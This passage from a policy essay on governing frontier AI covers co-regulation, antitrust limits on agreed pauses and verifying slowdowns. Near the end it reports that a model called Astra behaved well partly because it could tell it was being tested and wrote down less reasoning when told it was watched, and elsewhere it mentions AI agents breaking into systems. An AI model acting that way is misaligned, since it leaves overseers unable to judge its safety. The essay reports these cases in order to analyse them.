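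Even without such a law, the federal government has already blocked models. Lawfare reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models from the public, and that OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein called export controls a de facto kill switch with serious due-process problems. The government can evidently act quickly and forcefully, but without published standards, developers cannot know in advance which precautions would be enough. This power therefore gives them less reason to take precautions than a clear rule would.

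### Between a promise and a statute

A government can leave much of the technical work to private organizations and still make the result binding. Thomas (2026) compares several designs for doing this in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*.

| Arrangement | Who sets or checks the standards | Must companies take part? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 | Private verifiers that the state certifies | No |
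| Private governance | Competing private bodies that the government certifies | No, but members get protection from lawsuits |
| Regulatory markets | A government-organized group sets standards and licensed auditors check them | Yes |
| Supervised industry body | The industry, subject to a public agency | Yes |

Thomas favors the last of these, a form of co-regulation with a long history in American finance. Every brokerage firm that trades securities with the public must join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which has more than 3,000 member firms and a $1.3 billion budget funded by industry fees. FINRA writes rules, inspects members, and can fine them or bar them from the business. A public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. The SEC requires most of FINRA's directors to be independent of the industry and must approve major rules. Minor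 rule changes take effect immediately, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse them.

For AI, Congress would create a supervising agency and require every frontier developer to join one industry body. Thomas suggests building that body from the Frontier Model Forum, which all the major American developers except Musk's xAI had joined. If a model scored above a set level on a test of biological risk, for example, the body could require more tests before release. It could suspend a model released without those tests, and if the body failed to act, the agency could go to court.

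Compulsory membership would fix an obvious weakness of the September 2026 accord, which is that Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it. It would also give rivals legal authority to agree on safety rules, which antitrust law might otherwise hinder. The nuclear operators' institute had no such supervisor, although its members knew that a federal regulator could close their plants.

FINRA is an imperfect model, however. Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen members, each with a seat on the board, so a few large companies could dominate it more easily than any broker could dominate FINRA. To prevent this, Thomas proposes strong independent directors, protection for whistleblowers and an agency willing to intervene. The SEC has repeatedly concluded that the benefits of the arrangement in finance outweigh its weaknesses, but it helps to run that system, and the design is still untested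 on AI developers.

### Capture by the largest companies

David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of stirring up fear to get regulations that would hurt startups. The underlying argument is that much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If every company must spend $5 million on lawyers and testers, that is 1% of revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million but 0.05% for one with $10 billion. A large developer might therefore welcome a rule that burdens its smaller rivals much more than itself.

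SB 53 largely avoids this problem by applying its main duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Thomas adds that training a frontier model already costs billions of dollars, so compliance would hardly be the main barrier to new competitors. This argument would be weaker if lawmakers later extended the rules to companies that build cheaper models.

There is plenty of evidence that AI companies influence the rules, but much of it shows them making the rules weaker. OpenAI's leaders opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and a kill switch. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The following year he signed SB 53, a less strict bill that lawmakers had softened in response to industry pressure. OpenAI (2025) wrote to Newsom asking California to align its rules with standards such as the EU code, which the company had just decided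 to sign. Common rules would avoid duplicated work, but they would also favor companies that had already adapted to the code.

Anthropic's conduct fits Sacks's theory better, since the company supported SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois and plans to spend heavily to promote mandatory testing. A company that sincerely fears the technology would probably do the same. Checking whether these laws keep out smaller competitors would test the theory better than judging anyone's motives, but SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and requires little of startups below its revenue threshold.

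### Lack of expertise

Regulators know less about frontier models than the people who build them, and government salaries make those people hard to recruit. The EU has tried to narrow this gap by appointing Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as the AI Office's lead scientific adviser and setting up a panel of 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Under Anthropic's proposal, the government could use private testers that it authorizes and inspects.

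The Hugging Face case provides some evidence on this objection. California's emergency office lacked the legal power to order a technical investigation, so it could not have learned what went wrong through more expertise alone. OpenAI had far more expertise than any regulator and still failed to notice the attack in time. But it took specialists from METR and Redwood to examine the agents' records, and a state agency would probably have needed similar help. It is not yet clear whether the AI Office can evaluate a frontier model competently, since its first known step was to ask companies for information.

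### Slowness

The evidence for this objection is already strong. California's first bill failed in 2024, its second took effect in January 2026, and by July it had missed the most important incident of its kind. In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes within two months (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The order covered a wider definition of reportable incidents, a kill switch and auditors who would work inside the companies. The state announced its next steps on November 18. But California has until May 2027 to publish its criteria for certifying independent verifiers under SB 813, and the main work on a register of AI auditors is not due until December 2027 (Asianet Newsable, *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*).

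Europe's AI Act has had similar trouble. Lawmakers wrote it for systems with a specific purpose and added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. They never adapted its definition of a serious incident to those models, so the definition fits the Hugging Face case poorly.

Part of the delay in California was a political choice. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state policy by about two years. But early laws can also target the wrong things. Amodei defends Anthropic's earlier preference for disclosure rules by arguing that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them.

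Lawmakers can reduce this problem by letting an agency update the details. The Institute for Law & AI wants California's emergency office to be able to add new kinds of reportable incident by regulation. It also wants certain events, such as an AI escaping its developer's controls, to be reportable even if they cause no harm. SB 53 already requires a yearly review of its definitions from 2027, but the reviewers can only recommend changes. FINRA can make minor changes faster than either arrangement would allow, and an AI body with similar powers could probably revise a test within weeks of noticing that it was out of date.

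### Models built abroad or released openly

A state can't easily fine a developer that does no business there, and nobody can recall a model once people around the world have downloaded it. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, acknowledges that "countless" open models are already available and that many come from overseas. A kill switch at OpenAI's headquarters would not shut down copies of another company's model on other people's computers.

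The EU can regulate foreign companies that want to sell there, much as its carbon border charge applies to foreign steelmakers. This works only as long as companies find the European market worth the burden of complying, and Trump's reaction to the Google fine shows that other governments may retaliate. Developers are also learning to train capable models with less computing power, so a model could soon match today's best while staying below California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The Institute for Law & AI recommends that reporting duties cover every general-purpose model a frontier developer builds, including unreleased ones. That would close the gap for large American companies but not for developers to whom no American law applies.

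There is little sign so far that regulation is driving AI companies out of California. The state attracted $366 billion in AI venture capital in 2026, about 90% of all venture capital in the United States, according to an August report cited in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). But SB 53 costs a frontier developer very little, because it mostly requires companies to publish documents and report rare events. A rule that delayed each new model by several months would give companies a much stronger reason to move and foreign rivals more time to catch up.

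## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier AI together

In the second half of 2026, several leaders of frontier developers said they would welcome a rule that slowed their companies down. They thought AI was advancing faster than anyone could make it safe, and that no company could hold back alone without falling too far behind. Such a slowdown would require them to give up far more than publishing documents does. A long one would also have to involve their competitors in China, where American law does not apply.

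### Two earlier calls for a pause

Biologists once paused some of their research by agreement. In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford published a letter in *Science* about recombinant DNA, a new technique for joining genes from different organisms. They asked colleagues around the world to put off experiments that might give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, or that put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. Researchers generally complied. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for the more dangerous experiments. In 1976, the National Institutes of Health, which funded much of American biology, made such precautions a condition of its grants.

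This pause required little sacrifice, because it lasted about seven months, covered only a few kinds of experiment, and came before there was a biotechnology industry that could lose sales. It was also hard to break in secret, because biologists get credit for an experiment only by publishing it, and the people who decided on their next grant would have seen the publication. Funders later used this power against Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, who lost some of his federal funding after treating two patients with recombinant DNA without permission in 1980.

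In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, called on all AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its open letter, but no laboratory paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, says this was because none could be confident the others would follow. A company that kept training in secret, unlike a biologist working in secret, could still profit from the work, because customers pay for a better model even if its maker doesn't explain how it was trained.

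In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives a different reason for ignoring the 2023 letter. He thinks the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, so the companies would not have known what to do with a six-month pause. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 models could deceive people and break into computers, and he believes researchers could learn a great deal from them if given the time.

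### From a staff statement to a proposed law

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta, published the statement "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026). Within a week it had 1,324 signatures (Willison, 2026). The AI Daily Brief reported that Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and of Meta's AI division had signed. The signatories wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone.

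They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for a slowdown. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so companies could support the statement without giving anything up, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Fist and Khan point out in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that the request rests on three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would be seriously dangerous, and the ability to slow down is a good way to handle the danger. Fist and Khan are unsure how soon automation will come, but they still favor preparing for it, as long as the preparations would do little harm if the fears prove exaggerated.

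In September Amodei called for the slowdown to begin, for two reasons. AI was doing more and more of the work of building better AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and this had drastically sped up progress since about that summer. The break-in at Hugging Face had also convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents might take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

He proposed three steps. Each frontier developer would let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Developers in democratic countries would agree, with their governments' help, on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would also seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic could take only the first step by itself, and committed to it at once. *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (Goertzel,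 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk supported the essay, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported it more cautiously, but the White House pushed back.

On November 30, Amodei published a second essay with five principles for a federal law. The table is based on two summaries: InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), from a Greek news site, and Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), from a conservative American site that opposes the plan.

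| Principle | What the law would do |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Require companies to assess a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, and to disclose serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Have government agencies or licensed organizations test models, and let the government block dangerous ones |
| Embedded evaluators | Give evaluators employee-like access at every frontier developer |
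| Speed limit | Make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly better model to help build its successors |
| Pacing the frontier | Let an agency block the training or use of models above set levels of ability unless safety and security have improved to match |

80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* distinguishes checkpoints, which stop a company only when it can't show that a model is safe, from speed limits, which slow everyone whether or not anything has gone wrong. Amodei wants both. A pause at a checkpoint lasts only as long as the problem does, but checkpoints rely on good safety tests, and the pause may come too late if the dangerous model already exists and someone steals it.

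The more useful the new model is for research, the more the waiting period would slow a company down. Suppose the model lets researchers work s times as fast. In W days of waiting without the new model, they do work that would have taken W/s days with it, so the company loses W(1 − 1/s) days.

| Research speed with the new model | Time lost with a 14-day wait | Time lost with a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
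| 1.2 times as fast | 2.3 days | 15 days |
| 2 times as fast | 7 days | 45 days |
| 5 times as fast | 11.2 days | 72 days |

The waiting period delays the company again with each new model. The rule would therefore slow the company only a little while AI gives researchers modest help, but much more once AI does most of the research itself, which is the situation Amodei fears. He compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, with an exemption for safety work.

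On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an article called "People Must Remain in Control of the Future". It suggested flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI system may become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Setting such a limit requires a way to measure AI systems against people. Existing models are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so no single number describes how they compare.

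According to thezvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI has also suggested tracking a model's perplexity, which falls as the model gets better at predicting unseen text. Researchers can measure perplexity during training, before anyone uses the model, but it does not directly measure whether the model can hack a power grid. Nathan Lambert, a guest on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, doubts that anyone can measure the frontier at all, although he still prefers pacing to a pause.

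### What one company can do alone

Anthropic voluntarily postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next frontier model from November 2026 to January 2027. It wanted to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behavior fits what people intend. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay, which would last at least six weeks, and that the company would extend it if it was not satisfied by January. Dozens of technical staff moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were to follow.

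According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI, Amodei called the delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But a company that slows down alone can postpone the first dangerous model by at most its lead over the next company.

A 42-day delay would gain the world 42 days if Anthropic would otherwise have built that model 60 days before anyone else, five days if its lead was five days, and nothing if a rival was going to build it first. Anthropic also continued its smaller experiments, so it may make up some of the lost time.

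The delay may still be worthwhile for other reasons. Better protection against theft is useful whatever rivals do, and Anthropic hopes to show lawmakers that pacing can work. But the delay does little to postpone the danger if rivals are close behind, and it sets Anthropic back either way. If all the developers near the frontier waited 42 days, they would postpone the danger by something much closer to 42 days.

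Pausing alone will probably set a company back further as AI speeds up research. 80,000 Hours explains that a company that pauses for a month today falls about a month behind its competitors. If a competitor's AI could do all the research and worked three times as fast as today's researchers, the same pause would put the company three months behind at today's pace. Companies are therefore least likely to pause voluntarily during recursive self-improvement, when a pause would be most valuable.

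OpenAI faced the same pressure in 2026. The company paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. Outside testers then said they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

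According to UA.News, Amodei concludes that only a law can make every company comply. He welcomed the September accord but argued that the public is in danger if even one company abandons its voluntary commitments. In a passage quoted by thezvi, he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". A careful company can reduce the risk from its own models, but not the risk from a careless competitor's. A law would restrain the careless company directly. It would also assure the others that they weren't giving up their competitive position for nothing, whereas a promise would assure them only if they believed it.

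This is a good argument for making the rule compulsory, but a law that applies to everyone does not ensure that everyone complies. Thezvi doubts that lawmakers can describe a risk assessment precisely enough to stop a reluctant company from doing a superficial one. Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and kept a separate one for its own use. A law also needs penalties large enough to matter to companies that earn billions of dollars, which SB 53 lacks.

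Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and to leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they followed the rules. Liability would give companies a reason to take precautions lawmakers had not thought of. But a court can award damages only after the harm has happened.

### Why an agreed pause might be illegal

Without such a law, developers that want to slow down together face the problem Felstead describes. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harm to competition, but they automatically condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output. If oil companies agreed to pump less oil, a court would not consider whether they meant to protect the climate. A pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors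 to stop developing and releasing products.

The danger depends on how firmly the companies commit. Felstead discusses a plan by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which evaluators test each frontier model for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses and tells the other developers, who stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with those abilities.

A company that decides for itself whether to pause breaks no law, because there is no agreement, but it has no promise that its rivals will pause too. If the companies all sign a formal agreement to pause, a court might treat it as an illegal limit on output. Separate contracts with the same auditor, who would tell each company when to pause, are easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

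An agreement strong enough to solve the collective-action problem is the kind most likely to break the law. Companies that do not trust each other enough to pause without guarantees would want a written commitment, a duty to notify one another, inspections and penalties for cheating. Each of these would help a prosecutor prove that an agreement existed and what it required.

Safety may not be an acceptable defense even if a court does weigh the benefits. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which is based on the assumption that competition is good for people. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, where the danger could be catastrophic and would fall largely on outsiders.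 But a company's lawyers have to consider the risk that a court would disagree. Anyone harmed by an illegal agreement can sue for three times the damage, and state attorneys general can bring cases even if federal officials choose not to.

Officials have sometimes said that cooperation on safety needs no exemption from antitrust law. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced that the law did not bar companies from legitimately sharing information about cyberattacks. Congress gave companies an exemption for sharing cybersecurity information the following year, which suggests that official reassurance had not been enough. The agencies' reasoning would probably also let AI companies warn one another about a dangerous flaw, but it would not cover an agreement to stop training models. The two agencies have since opened an inquiry into new guidance on cooperation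 between competitors. That guidance could explain which safety agreements they would tolerate, but it would not bind courts or private plaintiffs.

A statute would largely remove the difficulty. If Congress required every frontier developer to stop when a model reached a certain level of ability, companies that stopped would be obeying the law rather than conspiring. They would again face legal risk if they agreed among themselves to do more than the law required. Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution, but in June 2026 he saw no sign that it was close. He opposes a general exemption because a few large companies could use it as cover for ordinary collusion. ACEA's promise to the European Commission raised less difficulty because it limited cars' emissions but not the number of cars manufacturers could sell.

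### How to check that a company has slowed down

Outsiders can't verify whether Anthropic has delayed its next model. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see the day training begins. The best public evidence is the documents Anthropic filed in October before selling shares, which already mentioned a delay of "more than a month". The filing is more believable than a blog post because a company can face legal penalties for making false statements to investors.

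Embedded evaluators could see much more because they could read the schedules, ask engineers which models they use, and look for signs that a company was using a new model for research before the waiting period ended. Four METR researchers have already shown that visitors can estimate how fast a company is progressing. They spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and reported on November 5 that its models were improving about twice as fast as in previous years on well-specified tests. They attributed most of the increase to help from AI.

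Readers have to take much of that finding on trust. Anthropic redacted the most important data because competitors could have used it to speed up their own research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR also depends on Anthropic for access. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the officials who supervise banks from inside, but Karpf replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that banks take those officials seriously because the government can impose heavy penalties. A METR employee who finds a breach can only publish it.

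Even evaluators with legal powers could miss forbidden work that a company does through a contractor or at a site they do not visit. The exemption for safety research is another weak point, because training a model to follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more useful. For now, Anthropic decides whether its own work of this kind counts as safety research.

Computing records would also help inspectors detect undeclared training runs. Suppose a frontier model takes 10²⁷ operations to train and each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. A data center with 100,000 chips would need about 116 days. A company would find it hard to hide a project of that size from an inspector who compared its records with its chip count and electricity use. If the chips had done much more work than the company had declared, the inspector would have reason to investigate.

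But a test run 1% as large would take the same data center just over a day, and researchers can learn a lot from small runs. They also keep finding ways to train models with less computing power. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivaled the best American ones while reportedly using a fraction of the computing power. A limit on operations would therefore have to fall over time to have the same effect. Computing records would also do little to help enforce a waiting period, because a model that writes code for the company's own researchers uses chips in much the same way as one that writes code for customers. An inspector would need evaluators inside the company to find out what the work was for.

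Checkpoints require evidence that a model is safe, which is harder to get than evidence that a company has stopped training it. Testers found that about half the time, Astra could tell it was being tested, so its good behavior proved little. They also tried reading its written reasoning, but Astra wrote down much less when told that someone was reading. Because of these gaps, a company could mislead others about its model's safety or honestly misjudge it.

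### What an agreement with China would need

The United States and China have agreed on very little so far. In September 2026, during a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded. A hotline could, for example, keep one country from mistaking an attack by the other's runaway AI agents for a deliberate assault. Both governments have good reason to use it without being forced to, but it does not limit what either may build.

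The wider deal Amodei proposed would ban certain dangerous uses of AI, such as designing biological weapons. It would also require tests before release and limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* notes that he also wants to hold China back by tightening export controls on chips, cutting off Chinese companies' remote access to data centers, and making it harder for them to train models on the answers of American ones. Its subtitle, "Trade Throttling for Pacing", suggests that the United States could use these restrictions as bargaining leverage.

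Amodei hopes that slowing down will gain an extra year or two for safety research, but he estimates that American models are only 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers kept their present pace, an American slowdown could postpone dangerous AI by at most 6 to 12 months, because a Chinese company would then reach the same point. To gain more time, the United States would have to slow China down or persuade it to slow down.

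Some critics think the lead is already too small to give any of it up. Hot Air points out that a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index in November, and argues that Amodei's law would bind only American laboratories. President Trump has also cited the risk of China catching up as a reason for lighter rules, according to InfoCom. One index is weak evidence about overall ability, but the objection is serious because a law that slowed careful developers could let less careful ones take the lead without giving the world any extra time.

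A deal would last only if each country could detect cheating before the other had gained much from it. If both agreed to advance at half speed and one secretly returned to full speed, after six months it would be ahead by three months of full-speed progress, or more if AI was speeding up its research. But neither government is likely to welcome the other's inspectors into its most valuable laboratories. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* suggests drawing on arms control, where rivals have learned to check on each other without much trust, and giving the United Nations a role so that the rules do not come from one bloc.

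China's government has reacted coldly to Amodei's proposals. A Foreign Ministry spokesman warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run Global Times called the September essay a "Cold War playbook". But China's own AI safety framework warns about recursive self-improvement, while researchers at ByteDance and several Chinese institutions have published a road map toward it. American developers also fear the technology they are building. This shared fear gives the two governments something to negotiate about, though tighter export controls may make China less willing to believe that the aim is safety.

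Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants to reverse the order. The United States would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If that failed, it would resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead. Lifland's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, believes making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead would allow. Semafor's *View* says the group's plan for a joint pause of a couple of years reads a bit like a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set politics aside. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* also expresses more hope for domestic regulation than for international restraint, though not much for either.

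### Who would gain and who would decide

Many critics suspect that Amodei wants to protect Anthropic's position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but notes that Anthropic was ahead when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. Limiting the pace of development tends to keep companies in their current order, which benefits the leader. Anthropic sold shares for about $81 billion less than two weeks before the November essay, and the share price rose 15.9% on the day the essay came out. The rise is poor evidence of a motive, however, because index funds had to buy the shares that day whatever Amodei wrote.

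A company's private requests are better evidence. In September someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with several congressional offices. The bill would have overridden some state laws, and thezvi argues in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that it offered too weak a federal standard in return. Anthropic replied that the draft was a starting point and promised to leave the states a larger role. A critic quoted by Hot Air adds that the draft's threshold for a frontier model was 10²⁵ training operations, about 1% of what today's largest models use. Such a low threshold could burden smaller companies, although Amodei says he wants the rules to apply entirely or mainly to frontier developers. Lawmakers could answer both complaints by raising the threshold and keeping state laws in force.

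Others are more worried about the regulator. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei says a great deal about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). An agency that can block a model could use that power to punish a company the president dislikes, or to keep the best systems for the government. Anthropic's draft would have required the Commerce Department to ask a federal court to block a model, with an independent evaluator's assessment as evidence. This would be slower than an order from an official but harder to abuse. The government has already forced one company to withdraw its models without any published standard, so a law with a clear procedure might limit the government's power as well as add to it.

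Some people who share Amodei's fears think he asks for far too little. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, reports that Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, wants companies to pause until alignment and security are much better. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei answers that a pause is "infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build the technology first, expects enormous benefits from it, and believes companies can build it safely.

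A full pause would in one respect be easier to enforce than Amodei's plan, because inspectors would only have to check that nobody was training large models, not judge whether a particular model was safe enough. But a pause would give up more of AI's benefits, and each country would have a stronger reason to cheat. A permanent ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control", as Casar puts it, would also need a test that could recognize such a system before a company finished building it. The trouble testers had with Astra suggests that nobody has such a test yet.
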